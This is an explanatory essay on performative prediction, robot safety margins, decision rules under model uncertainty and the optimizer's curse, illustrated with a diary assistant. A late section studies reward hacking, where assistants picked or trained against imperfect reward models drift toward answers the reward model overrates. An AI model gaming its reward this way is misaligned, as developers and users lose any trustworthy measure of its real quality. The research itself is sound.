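A model of human behaviour can fit every past record and still be wrong once a system uses it, because people may react to the predictions or to what the system does with them. A prediction is performative if announcing it or acting on it changes the behaviour it predicts. This can happen in three ways.

People may respond to an announced forecast in ways that change its accuracy. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers leaving a concert. If a navigation app shows all of them that a back road is fastest, so many may take it that it becomes jammed. Such a forecast is self-defeating, because announcing it makes it less accurate. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, as when a poll shows one candidate ahead and people who want to back the winner then vote for that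 candidate.

People may also respond to an action without seeing the prediction behind it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two hospital models whose predictions can have opposite effects. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, and staff give those patients extra follow-up care, which can prevent readmission. The other predicts which patients will die. Doctors may respond to a high estimate by withdrawing life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted.

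Finally, people may respond strategically to the rule behind the predictions. A loan applicant who learns that a bank's model penalises open credit lines can close a few of them. Mathematical treatments usually assume that this changes how the applicant looks to the bank but not how likely they are to repay. Under that assumption, the number of open credit lines becomes a less reliable sign of whether someone will repay.

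These cases call for different remedies. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank whose interest rates affect defaults could predict the default risk separately for each rate it might charge, which means predicting the reaction to each possible action. This doesn't stop applicants from gaming the model, a problem the researchers consider harder to fix. The diary assistant could have the same problem if its user noticed that it never moves meetings marked "confirmed" and began marking every meeting that way.

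### Forecasts that stay true after publication

Long before machine learning, economists worried that announcing a forecast could make it wrong. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public forecast can, in principle, allow for its own effect. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts that year.

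*Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), gives a simple version of the argument. Let $R(f)$ be the share of people who will attend an event if the organiser publishes a forecast of $f$. A forecast of 0% can't be too high, and a forecast of 100% can't be too low. If $R$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes attendance jump, at least one forecast from 0% to 100% must be exactly right.

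A correct forecast may not exist if people's reactions don't change continuously with the forecast. Suppose everyone stays away if forecast attendance is 50% or more, and everyone comes if it is lower. No forecast is then correct, and the least bad one is 50%, which is wrong by half the population. A correct forecast may not exist even without such a simple jump. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating forecasts of social events have at least one correct version.

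A correct forecast may also be hard to find. Suppose an event's attendance is 80 minus half the published forecast, because people dislike crowds. The correct forecast is 53⅓, since 80 − ½ × 53⅓ = 53⅓. An organiser who doesn't know this might publish the last attendance figure as the next forecast. If people dislike crowds more strongly, so that attendance is 80 minus 1.5 times the forecast, the correct forecast is 32. The table shows what happens when the organiser starts at 80 in the first case and at 30, only two away from the correct forecast, in the second.

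| Round | Forecast (mild dislike) | Attendance | Forecast (strong dislike) | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 35 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 27.5 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 50 | 55 | 38.8 | 21.9 |
| 5 | 55 | 52.5 | 21.9 | 47.2 |

If people mildly dislike crowds, the forecast's distance from 53⅓ halves each round. If they strongly dislike crowds, its distance from 32 grows by half each round, until attendance alternates between 0 and 80. A more cautious organiser could avoid this by moving the forecast only halfway towards the latest attendance. Starting from a forecast of 30, the next three would be 32.5, 31.9 and almost exactly 32.

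### When retraining settles down

Developers often retrain a model when its predictions get worse, which is much like publishing the last attendance figure. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this process settles. Their main tool is the distribution map, $D(\theta)$, which gives the data that would result if a developer deployed a model with parameters $\theta$. In the attendance example, $\theta$ is the forecast and $D(\theta)$ is the attendance it causes. Retraining chooses the model that would have made the smallest error, or loss $\ell$, on the data that the previous model produced:

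$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. When the model changes by one unit, the resulting shift in the data therefore changes the slope of the loss by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. The loss curves upwards around its minimum at a rate of at least $\gamma$, so the minimum moves by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is less than one, each round of retraining changes the model less than the round before.

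For an organiser who minimises the squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the condition is that $\varepsilon$ is below 1. $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 when people mildly dislike crowds and 1.5 when they strongly dislike them. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that if any of their assumptions fails, retraining may never settle, although sometimes it still does.

A developer rarely knows $\varepsilon$, because it depends on how people would react to models that nobody has deployed. The theory also assumes that people have no memory, so the same model always produces the same data. But users may take time to notice that an assistant has started moving their meetings, and may stay wary of it after the developer reverses the change.

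### Learning and steering

Retraining can also settle on a bad outcome. Suppose a bank predicts that 10% of a group of borrowers will default, so it charges them a low rate, and 10% default. If it had predicted 30%, it would have charged a high rate, and 30% would have defaulted. Both forecasts are exactly right and stable, but the borrowers are much better off with the first. A bank that starts with the higher forecast will find no reason in its records to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs".

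A developer might instead look for the performatively optimal model, the one with the smallest error on the data that its own use produces. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, current data can show whether a model is stable, but showing that it is optimal requires knowing how people would react to every alternative. "Optimal" here refers only to predictive error, which a model can reduce by making people more predictable, whether or not this is good for them.

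Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to a video service. Suppose half its visitors have a 70% chance of watching a film, and the other half a 30% chance. The service promotes the film to people it expects to watch it and hides it from the rest. A visitor's real chance of watching rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the prediction is above 50%, and falls by 2 for every 10 points it is below.

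The stable predictions are 75% and 25%. Both match the real chances, and the average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal predictions are about 83% and 17%. Both are wrong, because the real chances are then about 77% and 23%. The average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.1833, because the service has pushed each group further towards what it was already likely to do.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two effects. If $\phi$ is the current model and $\theta$ is its replacement, the replacement's error on the data that it causes is

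$$\underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

The learning term measures how well the replacement predicts people as they behave now. The steering term measures how much the replacement's error changes because it alters their behaviour. When the video service replaces its stable predictions with the optimal ones, the learning term is 0.1944, worse than the stable predictions' error of 0.1875. Steering then reduces the error by 0.0111, which more than offsets the increase. A developer who saw only the final score could not tell that the model had become worse at predicting how its audience already behaved.

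A prediction can also be made in order to steer the outcome. A hospital forecasts readmissions so that it can prevent them, and would be wrong to judge the programme by whether the forecasts come true. Fybish and Susnjak describe two general attitudes to a prediction's influence, which are to treat it as potentially useful or to try to cancel it out. They cite the objections that welcoming influence may let the developer's values undermine the forecast's credibility, and that removing all of it may throw away real benefits.

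### Old records and new rules

The economist Robert Lucas raised a similar problem about government policy in 1976. Records might show that unemployment tends to fall when inflation rises. But if a government raises inflation to create jobs, firms and workers may come to expect it and set prices and wages accordingly, and the extra jobs may never appear. The Lucas critique is that a pattern found under one policy may disappear when the policy changes, because people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect.

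Lucas's critique led many economists to build forecasts on things a policy is less likely to change, such as people's goals. AI researchers who infer rewards from behaviour hope those rewards will be similarly stable. By the same reasoning, a user's past acceptance rate may not predict how they will react once they are told that the diary assistant will now move meetings on its own. They might start checking the diary more often, or stop entering tentative meetings.

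Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked when past records can reveal the effect of a prediction. Suppose a bank calculates each applicant's risk of default from income alone and uses it to set the interest rate, so everyone with the same income gets the same rate. If people with low incomes often default, the records can't show whether the cause is the low income or the high rate, however many loans they cover.

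Ignoring this effect can cause a large error. Suppose each extra point of predicted risk adds half a point of real risk, because the lender charges a higher interest rate. If a new model's predictions differ from the old one's by 10 points, a forecast of defaults based on the old records will be off by 5 points.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the bank can use its records to separate the two causes. The bank may have added some randomness to its predictions, so that similar applicants got different rates. It may have sorted predictions into a few levels, so that applicants with nearly the same income fell on opposite sides of a boundary. Or its model may have been much more complicated than the real relationship between income and default, so that its quirks produced useful variation. In each case, the bank must also have recorded its predictions, and the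 method assumes that those predictions don't change who applies or the applicants' characteristics.

### A new plan makes the calibration data obsolete

Conformal prediction, which sets a margin around a forecast from the sizes of past errors, depends on new cases being like the old ones. A robot that uses the margin to choose its path can break that condition, because its path affects how people move. If the margin is wide, the robot passes far from a pedestrian, who keeps walking straight. The forecast errors are small, so the next margin is narrower. The robot then passes closer, the pedestrian swerves, and the narrow margin no longer contains their path.

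One response is to keep measuring errors and revising the plan until it settles. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) applies the theory of performative prediction to simulated vehicles that plan around one another. In each round, its method runs the current plan, measures the forecast errors and calculates a new margin. To avoid large swings, it moves most, but not all, of the way to the new margin. The method converges if changing the margin by one metre always changes the next calculated margin by less than a metre.

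One experiment compared a single calibration on 1,000 recorded runs with four rounds of calibration on 250 runs each. Another version also retrained the forecasting model in every round. A run counted as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without any collisions. A position counted as missed if it fell outside the margin.

| Method | Missed, two vehicles (target: at most 15%) | Success | Missed, three vehicles (target: at most 10%) | Success |
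|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single calibration | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, which sometimes brought each other to a standstill, and far too bold with three. Ignoring people's reactions can therefore lead to mistakes in either direction, so a developer can't fix the problem just by widening every margin.

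Repeated calibration without retraining was less reliable. With three vehicles, it narrowly missed its target and succeeded slightly less often than the single calibration. Its margins also seemed to converge, but they began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds. The same thing would happen in the example with a strong dislike of crowds if the event organiser published a forecast of 31.9. The error would be tiny for several rounds and then grow.

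The method's first round is a more serious obstacle to using it around people, because it starts with no margin and the guarantee applies only once the process has converged. In the two-vehicle test, driving without a margin led to collisions in 43% of runs. This does no harm in a simulation, but nobody could collect the first round of data that way on a street.

### Limiting how much people can change

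Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, start from the safe end instead. Their robot begins with a margin wide enough to be safe and narrows it in stages. At each stage, it adds an allowance for how much people might change their behaviour in response to the new plan. If $r_{\text{old}}$ is the current margin and $q$ is the margin that recent errors would justify, the new one must satisfy

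$$r_{\text{new}} \ge q + \kappa\,|r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}|.$$

The number $\kappa$ limits how far people's paths can shift for each metre of change in the margin. Suppose a car starts with a margin of 2 metres, recent errors justify a margin of 0.8 metres, and $\kappa$ is 0.5. Cutting the margin straight to 0.8 metres would be unsafe, because the car would pass closer and people might react more strongly. The smallest acceptable margin is 1.2 metres. Moving from 2 to 1.2 metres is a change of 0.8 metres, so the car must add an allowance of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 metres to the margin justified by recent errors. The car then collects new data at 1.2 metres and repeats the calculation.

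They tested this with a simulated pedestrian who moves away from the car more strongly the closer it gets, and a forecast that deliberately ignored that reaction. The margin had to contain the pedestrian's whole path at least 90% of the time. With the allowance, the margin shrank to about 0.78 and met the target throughout. When they recalculated the margin after each stage without the allowance, the share of paths it contained fell almost to zero in the early stages, then recovered as the margin settled. A fixed margin of about 0.54, calibrated once, also contained almost none of the paths.

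In a second test, one simulated quadcopter flew among five others. The margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1, and the quadcopter made faster progress towards its goal. The test provides less evidence about safety, because no method had any collisions, even those without the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions and changed their behaviour very little.

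The guarantee depends on $\kappa$, which has to be below 1 for the simple formula to work and below ⅓ for the proof that the margin converges. The quadcopter test used 0.6, and the margin still converged. The theoretical limit on people's reactions grows so quickly with the length of the plan that it soon becomes impractical, so the paper suggests estimating the limit from reactions to several different margins. If the estimate is too low, the allowance will be too small.

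Some reactions may not have a useful limit. A bus driver might keep going unless a car is half a metre further forward. A small change in the car's plan would then change the bus's position by many metres, much as a small change in a forecast could empty the room in the earlier example. The diary assistant has a similar problem if it gradually makes larger changes. A user who doesn't mind a meeting moving within the same afternoon may strongly object if it moves to the next morning.

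The method also needs a lot of data. Each stage used 1,000 runs with the pedestrian and 200 with the quadcopters, all with the same plan. A company with a large fleet might be able to collect that many encounters with similar pedestrians, but an assistant can't observe one user's reaction to the same change 1,000 times.

### Simulating reactions to the current plan

A robot can avoid exposing people to its early plans by simulating how they would respond. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) have the robot do this while it is moving. The robot first plans a path as if its forecast of the crowd were exact. It then simulates the crowd's reaction to that path several times, measures how far the simulated people depart from the forecast, and sets its margins accordingly. It replans with those margins and can repeat the process before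 its next move.

In 100 tests with a crowd of ten, the margins were supposed to contain each person's position at least 95% of the time at each of five steps, which guarantees at least 75% for all five steps together. The new method reached 93%, and the older one, which took its margins from a simulation without the robot, reached 85%. Both exceeded the guaranteed minimum, but taking reactions into account improved the forecasts. The effect on navigation was small. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 tests with the new method and 99 with the older one, and took 11.1 seconds on average instead of 11.4.

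The formal guarantee is weaker than those results. It applies only if the plan and the simulated reactions have converged. Even then, the paper's lower limit on the chance of avoiding everyone starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 for each person at each step. For ten people and five steps, this gives 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.5, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee a 90% chance of avoiding everyone, the margins would have to contain each person 99.8% of the time at each step. They would be so much wider that the robot might not find a path through the crowd. This already happens sometimes with the current margins, and the robot then falls back on an earlier plan.

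### Does the simulation assume what it is meant to correct?

Huang and colleagues use two models of people: a neural network that forecasts where they will walk, and a simulator that determines how they react to the robot. The simulator can correct the network's errors, but the method has no way to correct errors in the simulator. If the simulator is wrong about how people react, margins that are right for the simulated crowd may be wrong for a real one. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that simulation works well when a developer already knows the distribution map in enough detail to reproduce it. But a developer who knew that much about people's reactions would have little left to correct.

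The experiment can't show how serious the problem is, because the simulated people in the tests followed the same collision-avoidance program, ORCA, as the people in the robot's simulator. Huang and colleagues think this is why one round of simulation worked about as well as ten, and they expect real crowds to require more. But more rounds would make the plan agree more closely with the simulator without making the simulator more realistic. A better test would use real people for the crowd, or a different program from the simulator's.

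The simulator is also likely to err in a dangerous direction. ORCA assumes that everyone helps avoid collisions, so a simulated pedestrian will step aside for the robot when a real one might be looking at a phone. Simulated customers in tests of chat assistants are similarly too cooperative.

An imperfect simulator can still be useful. The margin depends on the size of the forecast errors, so a simulator could be wrong about which way each person turns and still produce about the right margin. A developer can also add an allowance for the simulator's own errors, as Rahaman and colleagues did when they calibrated on artificial data, but estimating this allowance requires some real reactions to plans like the new one.

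A robot can also do without a simulator and adjust its margins as it observes people's real reactions. Huang and colleagues compared their method with one of this kind, which guarantees the right error rate only as a long-run average. When both robots replanned at every step, the adaptive robot's margins contained people's positions 96% of the time, compared with 90% for the other robot's, but it took 13.0 seconds to reach its goal instead of 11.3. The adaptive robot learned from the people it was moving among, so it had to start moving before it had enough evidence. In crowds of only five, it had fewer reactions to learn from, and in a notable number of tests its margins contained people's positions less often than the required 75% of the time.

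## Choosing an action when the model may be wrong

A system usually has to act before it has enough evidence to tell which model of people is right. Suppose the diary assistant has two such models. Model A gives a 99% chance that the user will welcome a rescheduled client meeting, and model B gives 60%. The assistant puts a weight of 80% on A and 20% on B. Leaving aside asking first, it can reschedule the meeting, send a provisional proposal or do nothing. As before, rescheduling gains 10 points if the user welcomes it and loses 50 otherwise, while the proposal gains 4 or loses 2 in the same two cases.

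| Action | Value if A is right | Value if B is right | Weighted average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reschedule | 9.4 | −14 | 4.72 | −14 | 15.6 |
| Send a proposal | 3.94 | 1.6 | 3.47 | 1.6 | 5.46 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.4 |

The regret of an action is how far it falls short of the best available action if a particular model is right. If model A is right, for example, sending the proposal is worth 5.46 points less than rescheduling. Averaging, one of three standard rules, selects the action with the highest weighted average, so the assistant reschedules. The other two are worst-case choice, which selects the action with the best worst case, and minimax regret, which selects the action with the smallest maximum regret. Under both, the assistant sends the proposal.

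### The case for averaging

Averaging assumes that the assistant can express its doubt about the models as weights, that a chance of annoying the user matters equally whether it comes from bad luck or from using the wrong model, and that the assistant should judge actions by their average results. The first two assumptions let the assistant merge the models into a single forecast of 91.2%. The third lets it compare actions by expected utility, and rescheduling scores 1.25 points higher.

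The first problem is that the assistant's choice depends on the weights given to the models. Rescheduling beats sending a proposal only if the merged forecast is above 88.9%, which means that model B's weight must be below about 26%. The assistant uses 20%. Bayesian learning can adjust the weights, but somebody has to supply the starting ones, and both models may fit a diary full of small changes equally well. In that case the choice depends on the developer's initial guess, and a guess of 30% would have led the assistant to send proposals.

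The second premise also omits a difference that matters when many people use the same assistant. Across a million users, random variation between individuals averages out, but uncertainty about which model is right does not. About 1% of users will be annoyed if model A is right, and 40% if model B is right about users in general. The chance of the second outcome is 20%, however many users there are.

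*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares averaging to a vote in a committee where one unknown member has the correct theory. If that member is in the minority, the others can outvote a correct warning. In the example, model B's estimate of a 40% chance of annoyance shrinks to 8.8% in the merged forecast, too low to change the decision.

### The case for preparing for the worst

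Worst-case choice assumes that nobody can justify the weights given to the models. If any of the listed models might be right, and the designer wants to promise a minimum result, the assistant should take the action whose lowest average result across the models is highest. The proposal is worth at least 1.6 points on average whichever of the two models is right.

A small error in the model can also do great damage. In *Game-to-Real Gap*, Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) studied games in which each player plans with its own model of the others. They proved that however closely the players' models agree, there are networks in which every player does worse than it expected by an arbitrarily large amount. These networks are specially constructed so that the players' choices strongly amplify one another, and many other networks are less sensitive.

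The guarantee of a minimum result is only as reliable as the list of models, and a longer list can stop the system from acting. For example, adding a model C that gives a 20% chance of a welcome, with a weight of one in a million, gives the proposal a worst case of −0.8, so the assistant does nothing. Model C would barely change a weighted average. Applying the rule to reactions instead of models would also stop the assistant from acting, even without model C, because there is always some chance that the user will dislike the proposal. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) reports that, in earlier experiments with learning agents, always assuming the worst did more harm than good.

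Minimax regret avoids this problem because it counts missed opportunities as well as losses. Adding model C leaves the largest regret at 5.46 points for the proposal and 9.4 for doing nothing, so the assistant sends the proposal. Its premise is that a decision should be judged by what a better-informed assistant could have achieved.

That premise makes the choice depend on options the assistant would never take. In the example with models A and B, imagine the assistant could also move every clashing meeting that month, gaining 22 points if the user welcomes it and losing 200 otherwise. This is a poor option by all three rules. But it would be worth 19.78 points if model A were right, which raises the proposal's largest regret to 15.84. Rescheduling the one meeting still has a largest regret of 15.6, so the assistant would switch from the cautious proposal to the bolder rescheduling only because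 a reckless option had been added.

*Quantile Maximization* describes a family of rules that ranges from worst-case to best-case choice. Each rule judges an action by one chosen point in its range of possible outcomes, such as the result the action has a 90% chance of matching or beating. These rules work badly when there are only two possible reactions. With a forecast of 91.2%, the assistant would reschedule if it used the 10th percentile, where the outcome is +10, and do nothing if it used the 5th, where the outcome is −50. It would never send the proposal, and making the loss ten times larger would not change its choice at the 10th percentile.

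### What doing nothing costs

Doing nothing scored zero in the table by assumption. If the clash means that the user misses the client, doing nothing might score −5. An assistant preparing for the worst would then do better to choose the proposal, whose worst score is −0.8, under model C. Estimating the score for doing nothing also requires a model of people, since it depends on whether the user would notice the clash in time.

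*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses inaction as a reference point, comparing an AI agent's results with a baseline in which nobody deploys the agent. It describes a catastrophe as the undoing of benefits that past human activity has produced. In the baseline, people carry on as they did before, and an agent that people already rely on cannot restore that situation just by stopping. If a user no longer checks their diary because the assistant does it, an assistant that stops acting leaves them worse off than if they had never had one.

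A car on the road may have no neutral action. In Tempe, Uber's test car waited one second before braking, which used up most of the time left before impact.

### Between the average and the worst case

Cohen and Hutter's proposal limits the agent's pessimism. The agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold $\beta$. It then takes the course of action with the best worst case among those models. With $\beta$ at 75%, the diary assistant would consider only model A and would reschedule. At 95%, it would consider A and B but not C, and would send the proposal.

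The proposal comes with an unusual guarantee about events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, within broad limits on how hard it is to compute whether $E$ has occurred. The chance that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true model and $c_E$ is the ratio of its belief in a second model to its belief in the true one. This second model is identical to the true one except that all rewards stop for ever once $E$ happens. Until then, the two make the same predictions, so no evidence can lower the second model's standing relative to the first. If $\beta$ is high enough, the second model is always on the agent's list, and any plan that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then takes another action or leaves the choice to a human mentor.

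This approach suits predictions of people's reactions because the designer does not have to foresee what would go wrong. No program has ever moved one of this user's client meetings unasked, so a pessimistic assistant would not be the first to do it. But the argument applies to every unprecedented event, including welcome ones, and the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If it initially gives the true model 1% of its belief, and the second model a thousandth of that, a 99% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that watching the mentor first would raise the agent's belief in the true model. The agent's list of models must still include the true one from the start, and the general method requires far too much computation to run.

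Another compromise is to limit the probability of harm and choose the best action within that limit. The developer then doesn't have to decide how many points to deduct for outraging a client. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, favour separating goals from constraints in this way. In their proposal, an AI system predicts which of its plans would violate rights such as those to life and property, and discards those plans before comparing the rest. A plan counts as a violation if a designated system of adjudication would judge it to be one. The constraint therefore also depends on a model of people, in this case the adjudicators.

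A risk limit of zero is rarely workable. Fisac and colleagues note that a forecast may give some probability to a person being almost anywhere, so a robot required to be absolutely safe might be unable to move. They add that even this safety would depend on the robot's model being right. Designers therefore have to choose a tolerable risk. A limit on each action can still allow a lot of harm over time. If an assistant makes 20 changes, each with an independent 5% chance of causing harm, it has a 64% chance of causing harm at least once.

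Applying the limit also requires a single probability, so the system must again decide how to combine the models. If the limit on an unwelcome rescheduling is 10%, the merged forecast of 8.8% would allow the assistant to go ahead. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a cautious but plausible model instead. The system multiplies each model's weight by the chance of harm it predicts, and uses the prediction of the model with the highest product. Here model A scores 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 and model B scores 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The system therefore uses model B's 40%, which is over the limit, so the assistant does not reschedule. Model C would score less than one in a million, so it does not affect the result.

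Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations, the true chance of harm will be no higher than the cautious model's estimate. The proof does not give a number of observations that is always enough, and it assumes the true model has some weight at the start. If the true model is not on the list, the system can become confident in a model that is badly wrong about a rare or untried action, as the diary assistant did with large changes.

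The rules differ mainly in how much belief in model B it takes to stop the assistant from rescheduling outright:

| Rule | Weight on model B that prevents rescheduling |
|---|---|
| Averaging | About 26% |
| 10% harm limit, merged forecast | About 23% |
| Pessimism with $\beta$ at 95% | 5% |
| 10% harm limit, cautious model | About 2.4% |
| Worst case or minimax regret | Any weight at all |

None of these thresholds is correct in general. A low threshold suits cases where a warning is likely to be right and the bold action offers little extra benefit, but it sacrifices a lot of value when the system's list includes many far-fetched models.

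### Actions that can be undone

The proposal does well under most of the rules because the assistant can withdraw it. A system can learn from a mistake only if it can still make a better choice afterwards. Cohen and Hutter note that nobody can guarantee, for every environment, a limit on how far a learner will fall short of the best possible behaviour, because some environments contain traps, where one wrong action permanently rules out good results. A system that doubts its model therefore has a reason to give up some expected value for an action it can undo.

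In the example, choosing the proposal over rescheduling lowers the average result by 1.25 points and cuts the largest possible loss from 50 points to 2. The average already includes the 50-point loss at its full weight, so the system needs a further reason to accept a lower average for a reversible action, such as the chance to learn something before the next decision or doubt about the weights.

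Whether an action is reversible also depends on how people react. The assistant can delete a proposal from the diary, but the client may remember that the user seemed unreliable. If an unwelcome proposal lost 20 points instead of 2, making a proposal would lose 5.6 points on average under model B, and an assistant choosing by the worst case would do nothing. Waiting can be irreversible too, since the other free slots may be gone by tomorrow.

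### The optimizer's curse

So far, each action's value under each model has been an exact number. In practice, a system estimates those values, and choosing the highest estimate introduces another error. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the chosen option's value should be expected to be lower than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average.

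Suppose the assistant is choosing between ten new times for a meeting. All ten are equally good, and its estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The time with the highest estimate is the one with the most favourable error, and that estimate will be about 1.54 points too high on average. If every new time would leave the user 1 point worse off, the one with the highest estimate would typically look like a gain of about half a point, and the assistant would move a meeting it should have left alone.

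The expected disappointment is smaller when the options differ more in true value. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to that paper, it is 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options, 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so the disappointment falls more slowly than that paper indicated.

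The curse also makes a system favour actions it knows little about. If ten times are equally good, but the system's estimates are typically off by 0.5 points for the five familiar ones and by 3 points for the five unusual ones, an unusual time will have the highest estimate in more than 90% of cases. A planner that searches for the best predicted reaction will therefore tend to find actions for which its model of people is least reliable.

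A model that is accurate on average can still lead to a bad choice. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and calibrated, the data come from a randomised experiment, and the analysts hold back part of the data for testing. The model fits a straight line to the effects of treatments of different strengths and predicts that the strongest will work best, but that treatment has no effect. The error barely affects the model's overall accuracy because the data contain few cases with treatments that strong, but it determines which treatment the analysts choose.

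### Over-optimized reward models

Chat assistants have the same problem with their reward models. A simple way to use a reward model is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest predicted rating. As $n$ grows, the chosen answer is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a winner's curse. Under the paper's assumptions, the true quality of the chosen answer rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once as $n$ increases.

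An imperfect reward model doesn't have to cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so picking the highest-scoring one does no harm, however many answers there are. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the kind of answer that heavy selection or training will find.

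When a reward is poorly chosen, scores can rise for a long time without any benefit. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal reasoning model with a reward for surface features, such as citations and legal jargon. That reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, while a separate measure of the true reward stayed close to zero. The experiment used a deliberately poor reward, so it shows how this can happen, but not how often developers run into it.

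A better estimate of the scale of the problem comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified theory, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in quality between answers, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data, and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. $K$ is the KL divergence between the trained assistant's answers and the original's, which measures how hard the developer has optimised. More optimisation can help while $K$ is the smaller of the two terms. Once $K$ exceeds the other term, only more data can raise the limit, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

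Because of the logarithm, the limit rises slowly as comparisons are added. If $p$ is one half, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, raises the limit by only about 40%, and doubling the limit from its level at 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

Their experiments fit this pattern closely. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and smaller models learned to predict its preferences. Each small model then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers, and the researchers recorded the highest true quality it reached for any number of answers. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the preferences contained no noise. Real raters disagree with one another and change their minds, and the large reward model is itself an untested model of people. Aouad and colleagues list testing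 with human preferences as future work.

More accurate reward models may not prevent over-optimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before scoring an answer consistently beat simpler ones in validation tests, but that this advantage shrank and often reversed when developers used them to train assistants. Retraining the reward model on new human ratings slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

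In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows exactly how the world works and pursues a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. If the objective contains too little information about what people want, and most possible outcomes are nearly worthless to them, the agent causes a catastrophe. Random behaviour would be safe under the same conditions, because reaching the extreme outcomes takes skill. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The theorem does not cover a system that keeps revising its objective as people react, and no real system knows the world perfectly. But it does show why improving a planner without improving its model of people can make outcomes worse.

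### Shrinking the estimates

One remedy for the optimizer's curse is to trust extreme estimates less. The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options as members of a group and pulls each estimate towards what is typical of that group. If the true values have a standard deviation of $s$ and the errors have a standard deviation of $e$, the corrected estimate is

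$$\text{group average} + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(\text{estimate} - \text{group average}).$$

Suppose the ten meeting times really differ, with $s$ and $e$ both equal to 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.18 points above the average. The formula halves this to 1.09, which is the true advantage, on average, of the time with the highest estimate.

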